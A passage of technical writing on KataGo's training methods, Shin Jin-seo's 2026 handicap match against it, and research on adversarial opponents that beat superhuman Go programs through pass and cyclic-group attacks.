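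KataGo also varies how long it searches. The network needs many games to learn to predict winners, and quick searches are good enough for playing them. But it needs long searches to improve its move probabilities, because a short search hardly departs from the network's first choice. KataGo therefore searches up to 1,000 positions on a quarter of its turns and uses the results for training. On the other turns, it searches up to 200 and plays the move without training on the result. This averages 400 positions per turn, so the same computation produces 2.5 times as many games as searching 1,000 every time, but 37.5% fewer training positions.

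A third change makes the search explore unusual moves more thoroughly. Wu noticed that even when random noise led the search to try a good move, it sometimes stopped exploring the move after a low first evaluation. AlphaGo's search had probably missed Lee Sedol's wedge in a similar way. Once a move at the root has been visited, KataGo therefore gives it at least √(2 · P · N) visits, where N is the total so far. With P = 0.025 and N = 800, the minimum is about six. Most of these moves are bad, so KataGo removes the extra visits from π before training unless the search found the move to be good.

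Several layers of KataGo's network also calculate averages and maximums over the whole board and pass them to every point. This helps with ko fights, for example, where the right local move may depend on threats elsewhere. The network predicts the opponent's next move as well as its own. Its inputs include liberties, pass-alive areas and the results of a ladder search, so KataGo brought back some of the hand-programmed Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had removed.

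To measure the contribution of each change, Wu repeated the first two days of training without it.

| Removed from KataGo | Elo rating | Extra training time needed for that rating with the part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,329 | – |
| Ownership and score | 1,139 | 65% |
| Whole-board averages and maximums | 1,153 | 60% |
| Go-specific inputs and rules for ending games | 1,168 | 55% |
| Varied search budgets | 1,242 | 37% |
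| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 30% |
| Guaranteed visits and their removal from π | 1,276 | 25% |

The extra time is relative to what the complete program needed to reach the same rating. Multiplying these factors gives about a ninefold speedup, well below the estimated fiftyfold. Wu thinks some of the changes would help more in longer runs, and that differences in software and hardware explain part of the remaining gap.

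KataGo trained on different board sizes, komi values and rules, so a single network can handle them all.

Even with these savings, self-play teaches a program less as it improves, because the program learns most from positions whose results it predicts badly, and these become rare. Tsai and colleagues trained a program to recognise positions where its estimates differed most from the eventual result, then restarted self-play games from them. On a 9×9 board, this raised an already strong program's win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while ordinary AlphaZero training brought no improvement. The method still can't find errors that both sides make in the same way.

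### KataGo's recent versions

Wu's last official training run ended in June 2020. Volunteers have continued it since that November, and by July 2026 they had contributed 95 million games, compared with 4.2 million in the 19-day run. KataGo's training site lists 1,413 contributors, but only 30 in the latest week.

In April 2025, KataGo version 1.16.0 began to record data for training networks that would estimate the value of each possible move directly, and it supported boards of up to 50×50. The release of 25 May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), was a smaller update, judging by its title.

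In March 2026, a contributor called hzy released a network trained mostly on KataGo's existing games with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. In April, hzy and the company ZhiziGo provided a larger network with 40 blocks and 768 filters per layer, compared with 20 blocks and 256 filters in the 2019 network. By July, the April network had the highest reliable rating on the site, although the site compares networks at equal numbers of visits, which favours large, slow ones.

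In the summer of 2026, KataGo also added support for transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. Unlike a convolutional layer, a transformer layer can relate any two points on the board directly. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis based on KataGo, adopted the strongest transformer network about a week after its release. Its *Transformers are here* reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

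### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks, so they don't measure how much stronger it is than people. ELF OpenGo won every game it played against top professionals in 2018. Shin, who had since risen to first in the world, said in 2026 that winning an even game against AI was impossible. That July he played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. The Korea Baduk Association organised the match to mark ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

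| Game | Date in July 2026 | Winner | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | KataGo | Resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, Shin had five hours per game and one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations per move. Press reports did not identify KataGo's hardware or network. If a variation means one visit, KataGo ran at about 1,300 visits per second, slightly slower than ELF OpenGo on a single GPU in 2018. However, KataGo's recent networks are much larger and need more computation per visit.

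Shin had studied KataGo for months and planned to avoid fights, since complications would give the stronger player more chances to catch up. In the first game, his estimated chance of winning briefly exceeded 99% before he made a mistake in the lower right corner. In the second, he played a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board early. At move 102 he departed from his plan and cut KataGo's large central group in two. He said afterwards that he would not have risked this if he had been short of time. KataGo still recovered about 14 of the 18 points. In the third game, Shin concentrated on territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

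The result was better than many had expected. According to The Korea Times, some analysts had thought even six stones might be necessary. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, believed that without ten years of training with AI, people would have struggled even with three stones.

Shin did not think his win compared with Lee's, and he could not say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones. Three games are too few to tell whether he would. If his chance of winning each game were only 30%, he would still win at least two of three about 22% of the time.

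Handicap games may also understate KataGo's advantage. Shin observed that KataGo does not take desperate risks when behind. Its search models the opponent as playing about as well as KataGo, so it gives little value to a trap that only a human would fall into.

The Korea Times described Shin as the first person to win an official match against KataGo under the event's handicap format. People had already beaten the program in even games by exploiting its errors with cyclic groups, whose stones form a closed ring, so headlines that called Shin's win the first by a human over KataGo, without those conditions, were wrong.

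## Early methods for finding errors in AlphaGo-style programs

AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games, and ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against professionals. These results show that the programs were much stronger than opponents trying to play good Go, but they do not rule out an opponent that plays badly in general yet can steer one program into positions it misjudges.

### Non-transitive play and exploitability

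Go could contain cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent that loses to an amateur might still beat a program that beats every professional.

Self-play can go round such a cycle while the program appears to improve. If a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each version to beat the one before, it moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Every version beats its predecessor, so the program's rating keeps rising, but it never becomes harder to beat. Some idealised forms of self-play provably avoid this, but the proofs do not cover programs like AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument that games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger, which would make cycles rare among top programs, but their own attack on KataGo is a counterexample.

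Exploitability measures how much more the best possible opponent gains against a player than it would against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player chooses each option a third of the time, and nobody can gain anything against that player on average. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each, the best response is to always play paper, which wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%. With a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1.

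A Go program that always made the same move in the same position would be extremely exploitable unless it played almost perfectly. An opponent who found one way to beat it with each colour could keep winning by repeating those two games. In practice, therefore, what matters is how hard such games are to find. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues use a simple form of poker to show that equally exploitable players can differ in how hard they are to exploit. A player who always folds and a fairly sophisticated program had almost the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the researchers' learning algorithm took longer to exploit the program.

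Researchers generally have to search the whole game tree to calculate exploitability exactly. They have done this for a form of Texas hold'em with about 10^14 decision points, but Go is far too large. They can still find a lower bound for a Go program. If some opponent wins 90% of its games against the program, the best possible opponent wins at least 90%. If researchers find no opponent that beats the program, one may still exist.

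Solved games give some idea of how far strong play can be from perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared an AlphaZero-style program with an exact solver for Connect Four. The program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, but it made errors in all 60 games it played against itself. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some of these errors may only have delayed a win. In one game, though, errors switched the position between won, drawn and lost.

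### Collecting hard positions

No exact solver exists for full-size Go, so people first looked for errors in positions where they already knew the answer, such as ladders. Tian and colleagues took 100 ladder positions from games that ELF OpenGo had played on the Computer Go Server, each from the moment when the ladder decided the game. The program handled these positions worse each time the developers reduced the size of its training adjustments, then recovered.

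Search does not solve the problem, because a long sequence of correct moves is improbable even if the network gives each one a high probability (Facebook AI, 2019). If the search chose moves by these probabilities alone, at 95% per correct move, it would follow a 30-move ladder correctly only 21% of the time.

Wang and colleagues, drawing largely on discussions with KataGo's developer David Wu, list other errors that players had found in Go programs.

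- **Liberties.** Programs sometimes failed to see that they could capture a very large group, or were about to lose one, when an intermediate player would have noticed.
- **Long corner sequences.** Some variations of the Flying Dagger, an opening named after the professional Mi Yuting, require unusual moves that programs did not find.
- **Mirror Go.** An opponent who copies every move on the opposite side of the board occasionally wins if the program never happens to play a good move that breaks the symmetry.

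KataGo's hand-programmed inputs help it with liberties and ladders, and its developers added many Flying Dagger variations to its training. Such fixes work only for errors that someone has noticed. Wang and colleagues did not know that programs misjudge cyclic groups until they had trained an opponent that exploited this error.

They also built a position by hand where Black has several separate columns of stones next to a large white group. Black wins by connecting all the columns and capturing the group. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two; otherwise, Black connects any two that are still separate. A person can see this at once, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. If Black misses a single answer, White can break through, much as a safe group could die in Monte Carlo playouts after one missed answer.

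The most famous hard position is problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection that Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled in 1713. Black is to play and win on a full board. The position contains an exceptionally large hanezeki, a very rare kind of seki. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's development, calls it possibly the hardest Go problem in the world. According to *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019)*, a website about the problem, neural networks have difficulty with it because they handle large capturing races badly, have probably never seen a position like it, and cannot correct their judgement during a game.

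Extra training can address the lack of similar positions. *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, by Friday9i, describes training a special version of KataGo for 11 months with help from Wu and an expert on the problem, who supplied new positions. A later page on the same website, *Igo Hatsuyôron 120*, reports that the program found its best line of play in less than four months. Seven more months of training, including attempts to make it explore other moves, did not change that line. This is good evidence for the solution but not a proof. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) still describes the results of such attempts as not definitive.

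The solver by Shih and colleagues gives exact answers to smaller problems. When it proves that a group lives, it records the part of the board on which the proof depends, called the relevance zone. The attacker's moves outside the zone cannot change the result, so the solver can skip them. It solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book by the professional Cho Chikun within five minutes each. In one of the seven problems they examined closely, it found a second correct first move where the book gives only one. The proof showed that the network guiding the search had misjudged the first two moves of both solutions. However, this method needs a local problem with a clear goal, such as making a group live, and cannot yet check a judgement of the whole board.

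### Adding meaningless stones

Image classifiers make strange mistakes on pictures changed in ways that people hardly notice. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) looked for similar errors in Go. The researchers took positions from real games and added either one stone or one of each colour, without changing whose turn it was. Each added stone had to be meaningless, which meant it changed the estimated win rate by no more than 10 percentage points, and had to lie inside territory that one side already controlled.

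KataGo with 800 visits served as the examiner that judged these conditions. Since it might make the same mistake as the program under test, Lan and colleagues also made it consider the best move from the original position. They counted an attack as successful if the tested program had judged the original position correctly but then did one of two things:

- its win estimate for the altered position was wrong by at least 50 percentage points
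- it chose a move that reduced its chance of winning by at least 50 points, while its original choice would still have been good

A single game has about 600,000 altered positions, and the examiner needs 800 visits to check each one. To reduce the work, Lan and colleagues searched each game backwards. A stone that matters late in the game usually matters earlier too, so once they found that a stone mattered, they could rule it out for all earlier positions. They also ran the tested network first, which takes only one evaluation. If the true win rate has changed by at most 10 points and the network is wrong by at least 50, its new estimate must be at least 40 points from the original value. They could therefore skip positions with a smaller difference, which eliminated more than 99% of the altered positions. The search was usually over a hundred times faster than having the examiner check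 everything.

The attack was tested against four programs on 99 games, including games by AlphaGo Zero and finals between professionals. These are the shares of games in which it succeeded when the programs used their networks without search.

| Program | Wrong estimate, up to two stones | Bad move, one stone | Bad move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 92% | 97% |
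| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 87% | 96% |

A game counted if it had at least one successful position, so KataGo's 92% means that nearly every game contains a position where the network can go badly wrong. It does not mean that KataGo fails in most altered positions.

Lan and colleagues found that search made the attack harder. They tested this with KataGo on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, again adding at most two stones.

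| Visits per move | Wrong estimate | Bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

In one position, KataGo with 50 visits could kill a large white group by playing at E1. After Lan and colleagues added two irrelevant stones at the edge of the board, KataGo saved four of its own stones instead. The network had given E1 such a low probability that the search did not explore that move enough.

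Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of cases. When shown the original move for comparison, they could confirm all the mistakes that programs made without search, but only 70% of those made with search.

Many of the errors came from the network's reliance on the last move, which Clark and Storkey had warned about in 2014. The added stones were the most recent moves in the input, so they drew the network's attention away from the fight that mattered. Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's move probabilities for a position with its probabilities for the same position after reordering the recent moves. Without search, this reduced the attack's success rate at inducing bad moves from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two.

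Wang and colleagues object that a real opponent could not create these positions. The altered history implies that the program has just wasted a move, and an attacker who could force that could make it resign instead. This applies even when only one stone is added, because the program must then have either played that stone or passed. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer programs into the positions they found. Their results matter more for people who use a program to analyse arbitrary positions, although these users normally allow far more than 50 visits.

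### Training a best response

An attack that works in a real game has to reach the bad position by legal moves. Timbers and colleagues, at DeepMind and the University of Alberta, trained an opponent to do this. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, keeps the victim fixed. This makes the victim part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can look for the best response to it. In Go, the method closely follows AlphaZero's training, with one change to the search. On the adversary's turns in the search tree, it selects moves as AlphaZero would, using the adversary's network. On the victim's turns, it takes a move from the victim's policy network instead of looking for the best reply.

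Suppose a move sets a trap with only one correct answer, and the victim's network gives that answer a probability of 2%. AlphaZero's normal search would eventually find the answer and reject the trap. The adversary's search gives the trap a 98% chance of working. That estimate may be too high, because the victim also searches before it moves and may find the answer. Timbers and colleagues used the network alone as their model of the victim, even when the real victim searched with 800 visits.

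Timbers and colleagues first trained the adversary directly against two versions of AlphaZero with 800 visits. One version learned its evaluations from final results, as in the original program. The other learned from its own estimates 25 moves later and won about 77% of the games between them. The adversary won roughly 20% of its games against the original version and 40% against the stronger one. The researchers concluded that the stronger version was more exploitable, so choosing a program by head-to-head results could mean choosing the more vulnerable one. But the scores show only that this training method made more progress against the stronger version. They do not show that either version is exploitable, because a copy of either would win about half its games against it.

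A gradual approach worked much better. The adversary trained first against AlphaZero with 1 visit per move, then against versions with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the training curves, specify 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 visits. If wins count as +1 and losses as −1, these are average gains of 0.8 and 0.3. The adversary trained for only an eighth as many steps as the original AlphaZero.

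The victim was a DeepMind replica of AlphaZero. It never played people, so its strength at 800 visits is uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimated that strength by linking the replica's results to those of programs with known human ranks.

| Basis of comparison | Estimated strength at 800 visits |
|---|---|
| Pachi with 10,000 playouts | Close to the world's best player |
| Pachi with 100,000 playouts | About 100th in the world |
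| GNU Go | About 300th in the world |
| AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol | Slightly stronger than Lee |

They conclude that the replica was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman. All four estimates add up Elo differences across several programs, which assumes that strength is transitive. The comparison with Lee also treats AlphaGo as if it had played the match with one second of thinking per move.

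AlphaZero's hardware could run about 16,000 visits per second, and with that many visits per move it was rated 1,040 Elo points higher than with 800. The experiment therefore did not show whether more search would have stopped the attack. The replica was also private, so outside researchers could not test this. KataGo's networks were public, so Wang and colleagues could try a similar attack on a program that searched far more.

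## Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating in 2022. They estimate that the network plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move. These estimates are rough because they rely on the ranks of similar networks on KGS and on adding up Elo differences between programs.

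### What the attacker can use

The adversary can only place stones and pass, like any other player. It also has "grey-box" access to its victim, KataGo. It can give KataGo's network any position and read the output, but it cannot see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. The victim is frozen, so it does not learn from its defeats.

A high win rate alone would not show that KataGo has a flaw, because a version of KataGo trained for longer would also beat the old one. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much computation the adversary needed and checked whether it lost to players whom KataGo would easily beat.

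### Games against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues modified KataGo's training program to train an adversary. The adversary plays every game against KataGo, the victim, instead of against itself, a method they call victim-play. It learns only from positions where it is to move, because learning from the victim's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's search is similar to the one Timbers and colleagues used, but it takes the victim's replies from KataGo's network. If that network assigns a 70% probability to passing in some position, about 70% of the simulations that reach the position continue with a pass, even if passing loses the game.

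This search treats KataGo as if it played without looking ahead. A second version runs a complete KataGo search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. It predicts the victim much better, but an adversary with 600 visits would need about 2.5 million extra visits per move to model a victim with 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues used this version mainly to find out how much the simpler model weakens the adversary.

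The adversary starts with random weights. Its network is small, with 6 blocks to KataGo's 40, and needs about one forty-eighth of the computation per position. At first the adversary loses nearly every game, and these losses give it little information about which moves were better. KataGo's additional training targets help because the score and the ownership of each point vary even among lost games. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum of increasingly strong victims.

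1. The first victim is an early KataGo network with 6 blocks and no search.
2. When the adversary wins more than half its games, a later network replaces the victim. There are eleven networks, and the last is the 2022 one.
3. That network then begins to search, first with 2 visits per move, then 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072. The adversary now has to win 75% of its games before each increase.

Timbers and colleagues had increased only the victim's search. Wang and colleagues did not consider their method a major conceptual advance, but they used it to beat a stronger program than earlier work had.

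### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against networks without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games, or 99.9%, against the 2022 network playing without search.

The adversary takes one corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board. It then places a few stones in KataGo's area, where they have no realistic chance of living. KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The corner counts for the adversary because it contains no enemy stones. The empty points in KataGo's much larger area border stones of both colours, so they count for neither player.

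Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, although it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, almost exactly the true win rate. A neural network can therefore learn to judge these positions, but KataGo's had not, probably because they are very different from the positions in its self-play games.

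### Whether the pass was a mistake

Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won, because two people would agree that the adversary's scattered stones were dead, remove them and give KataGo most of the board. This was the main complaint in a Reddit thread that the user xutw21 started in November 2022, and in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Kellin Pelrine, a 6 dan amateur who later joined the project, at first suspected that the attack exploited KataGo's implementation of the rules rather than an error in its play.

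Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, answered on Reddit that KataGo had trained under the same scoring rules and that its network receives the rules as input. These rules remove dead stones only from areas inside pass-alive groups, and KataGo's groups were not pass-alive. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents.

A stronger reply is that KataGo stops making these passes when it searches. If it were correctly following a human convention, it would pass with search as well. Instead, it rejects the pass because search shows that the opponent could then end the game by passing too. One critic on LessWrong withdrew the objection for this reason.

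But this also makes the attack much less important in practice. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won only 15% of games. A more expensive search, which models the victim's search, raised this to 88%, but the adversary using it won only 8% when KataGo used 16 visits. The first version of the paper had reported a 54% win rate against 64 visits. According to the LessWrong discussion, KataGo's developer, David Wu, could not reproduce the passes when KataGo used even a little search. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the attack no longer worked at 32 visits.

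Wu also objected on Reddit to calling KataGo with 64 visits near-superhuman, because this is true only in positions like those it trained on. He still found the research interesting and said he would not be very surprised if a similar attack worked against KataGo with more search.

### Forbidding the pass

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo to prevent this kind of loss. The modified program can pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory, which it identifies with Benson's test. It also cannot play inside that territory, because a program that cannot pass might otherwise fill in its own eyes. The first adversary lost all 1,600 games against this version, which confirms that its earlier wins had depended on KataGo passing.

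The defence introduced a new weakness, because the right move in a seki is often to pass. In one position, the ordinary KataGo passes as Black and wins by 8.5 points, while the modified version has to play in the seki, loses its stones there and loses the game by 25.5 points. One experimental adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up such positions repeatedly. It beat the modified KataGo but lost to the ordinary one.

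### The cyclic attack

The main adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against the modified program exploits a different weakness, which the ordinary KataGo shares. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, called a cyclic group, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, follows one game in which the modified KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

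The adversary played badly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. Pelrine, who analysed the game, thought a strong human would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in the top left that looked dead. Elsewhere it stayed mostly on the second and third lines and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it leaves moves there unanswered.

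KataGo's stones around the square group joined into a ring. From move 74, the adversary took more than a hundred moves to surround the ring, using its apparently dead stones to help. At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. According to Pelrine, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that nothing could save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

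In most of its losses to this attack, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture, though sometimes it swings back and forth first. In a game where KataGo had 4,096 visits, its estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's estimates change much more gradually.

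The attack needs space. Although the adversary also trained on smaller boards, it built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12×12. The attack also risks nearly everything on the capture. The website's *Cyclic attack* page lists two sample games that the adversary lost by 155.5 and 231.5 points to the modified KataGo with 4,096 visits.

### How the adversary came to use rings

Nobody gave the adversary any information about rings. Pelrine looked at games from different stages of the adversary's 545-million-step training to see how its play changed.

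Early in training, the adversary beat weak KataGo networks with no apparent strategy. After about 220 million training steps, it consistently beat KataGo's 2022 network playing without search. It led KataGo to form one huge group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with kos and single stones that KataGo could capture at any time. KataGo would fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and the adversary would then capture the whole group.

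At the same time, the adversary began losing more often to the weakest network in the curriculum. Pelrine thinks this is because that network makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group. The stronger network played elsewhere for more points.

From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. It still could not beat KataGo with 4,096 visits, probably because its traps took so few moves that the search found the capture in advance. It learned to set traps that took more moves only near 500 million steps, and its win rate against victims that used search then rose sharply.

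### Win rates and computing cost

These are the results of the final adversary, with 600 visits per move, against the ordinary KataGo without the ban on passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| 10 million | 25 | 18 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of its games against the modified version and a slightly higher share against the ordinary one, although it had trained only against the modified version. Its success therefore did not depend on side effects of the ban.

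The last two rows are less precise. With 25 games, a 72% result is compatible with a true win rate between about 50% and 88%, so the fall from 82% may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also ran the largest searches on many threads at once, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker for the same number of visits. Even so, a search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer and is over a hundred times as large as those ELF OpenGo used against professionals.

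The table below compares the cost of training the adversaries with that of KataGo, measured in days on one V100, a data-centre GPU.

| | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's | Games played in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary for the pass attack | 20.4 | 0.13% | 91,800 |
| Adversary for the cyclic attack | 2,223 | 14.0% | 1.01 million |
| KataGo's 2022 network | at least 15,881 | – | 56.6 million |

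The figure for KataGo is a minimum, so the true shares are probably smaller. The cyclic attack used 14% of KataGo's computation but less than 2% as many games, because each game takes a lot of computation when the victim searches 131,072 positions before every move. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the modified program with 4,096 visits.

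### Losing to beginners

The adversary's 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points over KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 512 visits is more than 600 points above the best human, and it is stronger at 4,096. If strength were transitive, the adversary would be more than 1,200 points above the best human.

Beginners can beat the final adversary. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*. He beat the pass-attack adversary by more than 250 points each time. The researchers also ran the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu.

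The adversary can beat KataGo and still lose to a beginner only because KataGo makes specific mistakes that the beginner does not. If the adversary won by playing better in general, it would beat the beginner too.

The test was not entirely fair to the adversary, because its search assumed that its human opponents would move like KataGo without search. It might have won more games with a better model of them. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because their adversaries often did badly even against other KataGo networks. A strong player also does not need an accurate model of a beginner to win.

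### What more search achieves

With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly and no attack could work, but in practice its search is limited. The table shows the adversary's win rate falling as KataGo searches more. This is not clear evidence that search helps KataGo judge rings better, because the adversary assumes that KataGo does not search, and its predictions get worse the more KataGo does. KataGo may also build fewer rings when it searches more.

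To separate these effects, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. Wang and colleagues then let KataGo search these positions for longer.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
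| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

More search therefore corrects many of the mistakes when the search tree reaches the capture. If the tree stops earlier, KataGo depends on its value network, which wrongly rates the ring as safe. Gleave had expected this problem when he discussed the pass attack on Reddit.

An adversary can respond by setting its trap further ahead. The ten positions came from games by an earlier adversary, which had trained against victims using at most 256 visits. Pelrine compared 25 of that adversary's wins with 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo with ten million visits. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. Six of the earlier traps took only three moves, while all the later ones took at least five. Each extra move multiplies the number of lines KataGo may have to search.

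Some of the adversary's losses to large searches also came from its own mistakes. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with one million visits, and in five of them it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. In these five positions, Wang and colleagues replaced its simple model of KataGo with one that also modelled KataGo's search. The adversary found the right move in two of the positions when it modelled 10 visits, and in all five when it modelled 100,000. A better model would therefore probably have raised its win rate above 82%.

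Wang and colleagues concluded that search makes KataGo more robust but is not a practical defence by itself. In a final test, they took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits, each the last position in which it could still have won, and gave it one billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested retraining and a different network design in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

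## Why the programs misjudge groups that form a ring

Tests on other programs showed that the error that the cyclic attack exploits is common among programs built on AlphaGo's design, so it probably doesn't come from a peculiarity of KataGo's training. Researchers still disagree about its cause.

### The same error in other programs

Wang and colleagues tested their adversary, without retraining it, against two other open programs, Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo's 2022 network at 128 visits, which Wang and colleagues consider superhuman.

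| Program | Games | Won by the adversary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 132 | 8 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 142 | 5 | 3.5% |

The adversary won these games by capturing rings. It won so few that the difference between the two programs may be due to chance. Both rates are far below its 97.3% win rate against KataGo, but they are remarkably high for a program that loses to beginners. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers pointed out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's best player would rank among the top 250.

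The low win rates do not show that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo judge rings better than KataGo. The adversary's search predicted KataGo's replies, so the other two programs kept playing moves it had not predicted. Adversaries can also transfer badly between versions of the same program. By the end of its training, the pass-attack adversary beat KataGo's 2022 network almost every time but won only about 22% of its games against an earlier, weaker KataGo network.

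In a more direct test, David Wu, KataGo's developer, manually gave positions with rings to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program modelled on AlphaZero, and looked at their evaluations. All three badly misjudged the rings. He expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would also win consistently.

The error also affects programs whose code is not public. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports it in FineArt, a program by the Chinese company Tencent. According to Wang and colleagues, people outside the project have used the attack to beat FineArt, SAI, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues also list Golaxy, another Chinese program. The evidence one of the researchers cited for Golaxy is weaker because it is a video of the program misjudging prepared positions, not a lost game.

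### Beating the programs by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the 6 dan amateur on the project, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then used it without a computer's help. Like the adversary, Pelrine let the program surround a small group, then encircled the resulting ring and captured it.

Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. In the game against KataGo, Pelrine had set up the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the stones. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, according to *Human games*.

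The largest series was against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest program available on KGS at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also captured the ring in the other game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won each time. A professional who received nine stones would win almost every game against any opponent. At move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine's stones around the ring had many weaknesses, and the program could easily have made its group live or captured important stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227.

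The attacker needs ordinary Go skill to surround a large group without losing too much elsewhere. The attack does not require precise moves, so it is more useful to a person than a memorised sequence that works only if the program repeats an earlier game.

### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu thinks KataGo's network learned a method of counting liberties that works for ordinary groups but counts some liberties repeatedly when the stones form a large ring. He explained this theory on LessWrong in early 2023.

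Wu's first piece of evidence comes from positions that KataGo misjudged. When he changed them so that the outer stones still surrounded the inner group but no longer formed a closed loop, KataGo judged them correctly. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. The closed loop therefore seems to trigger the error.

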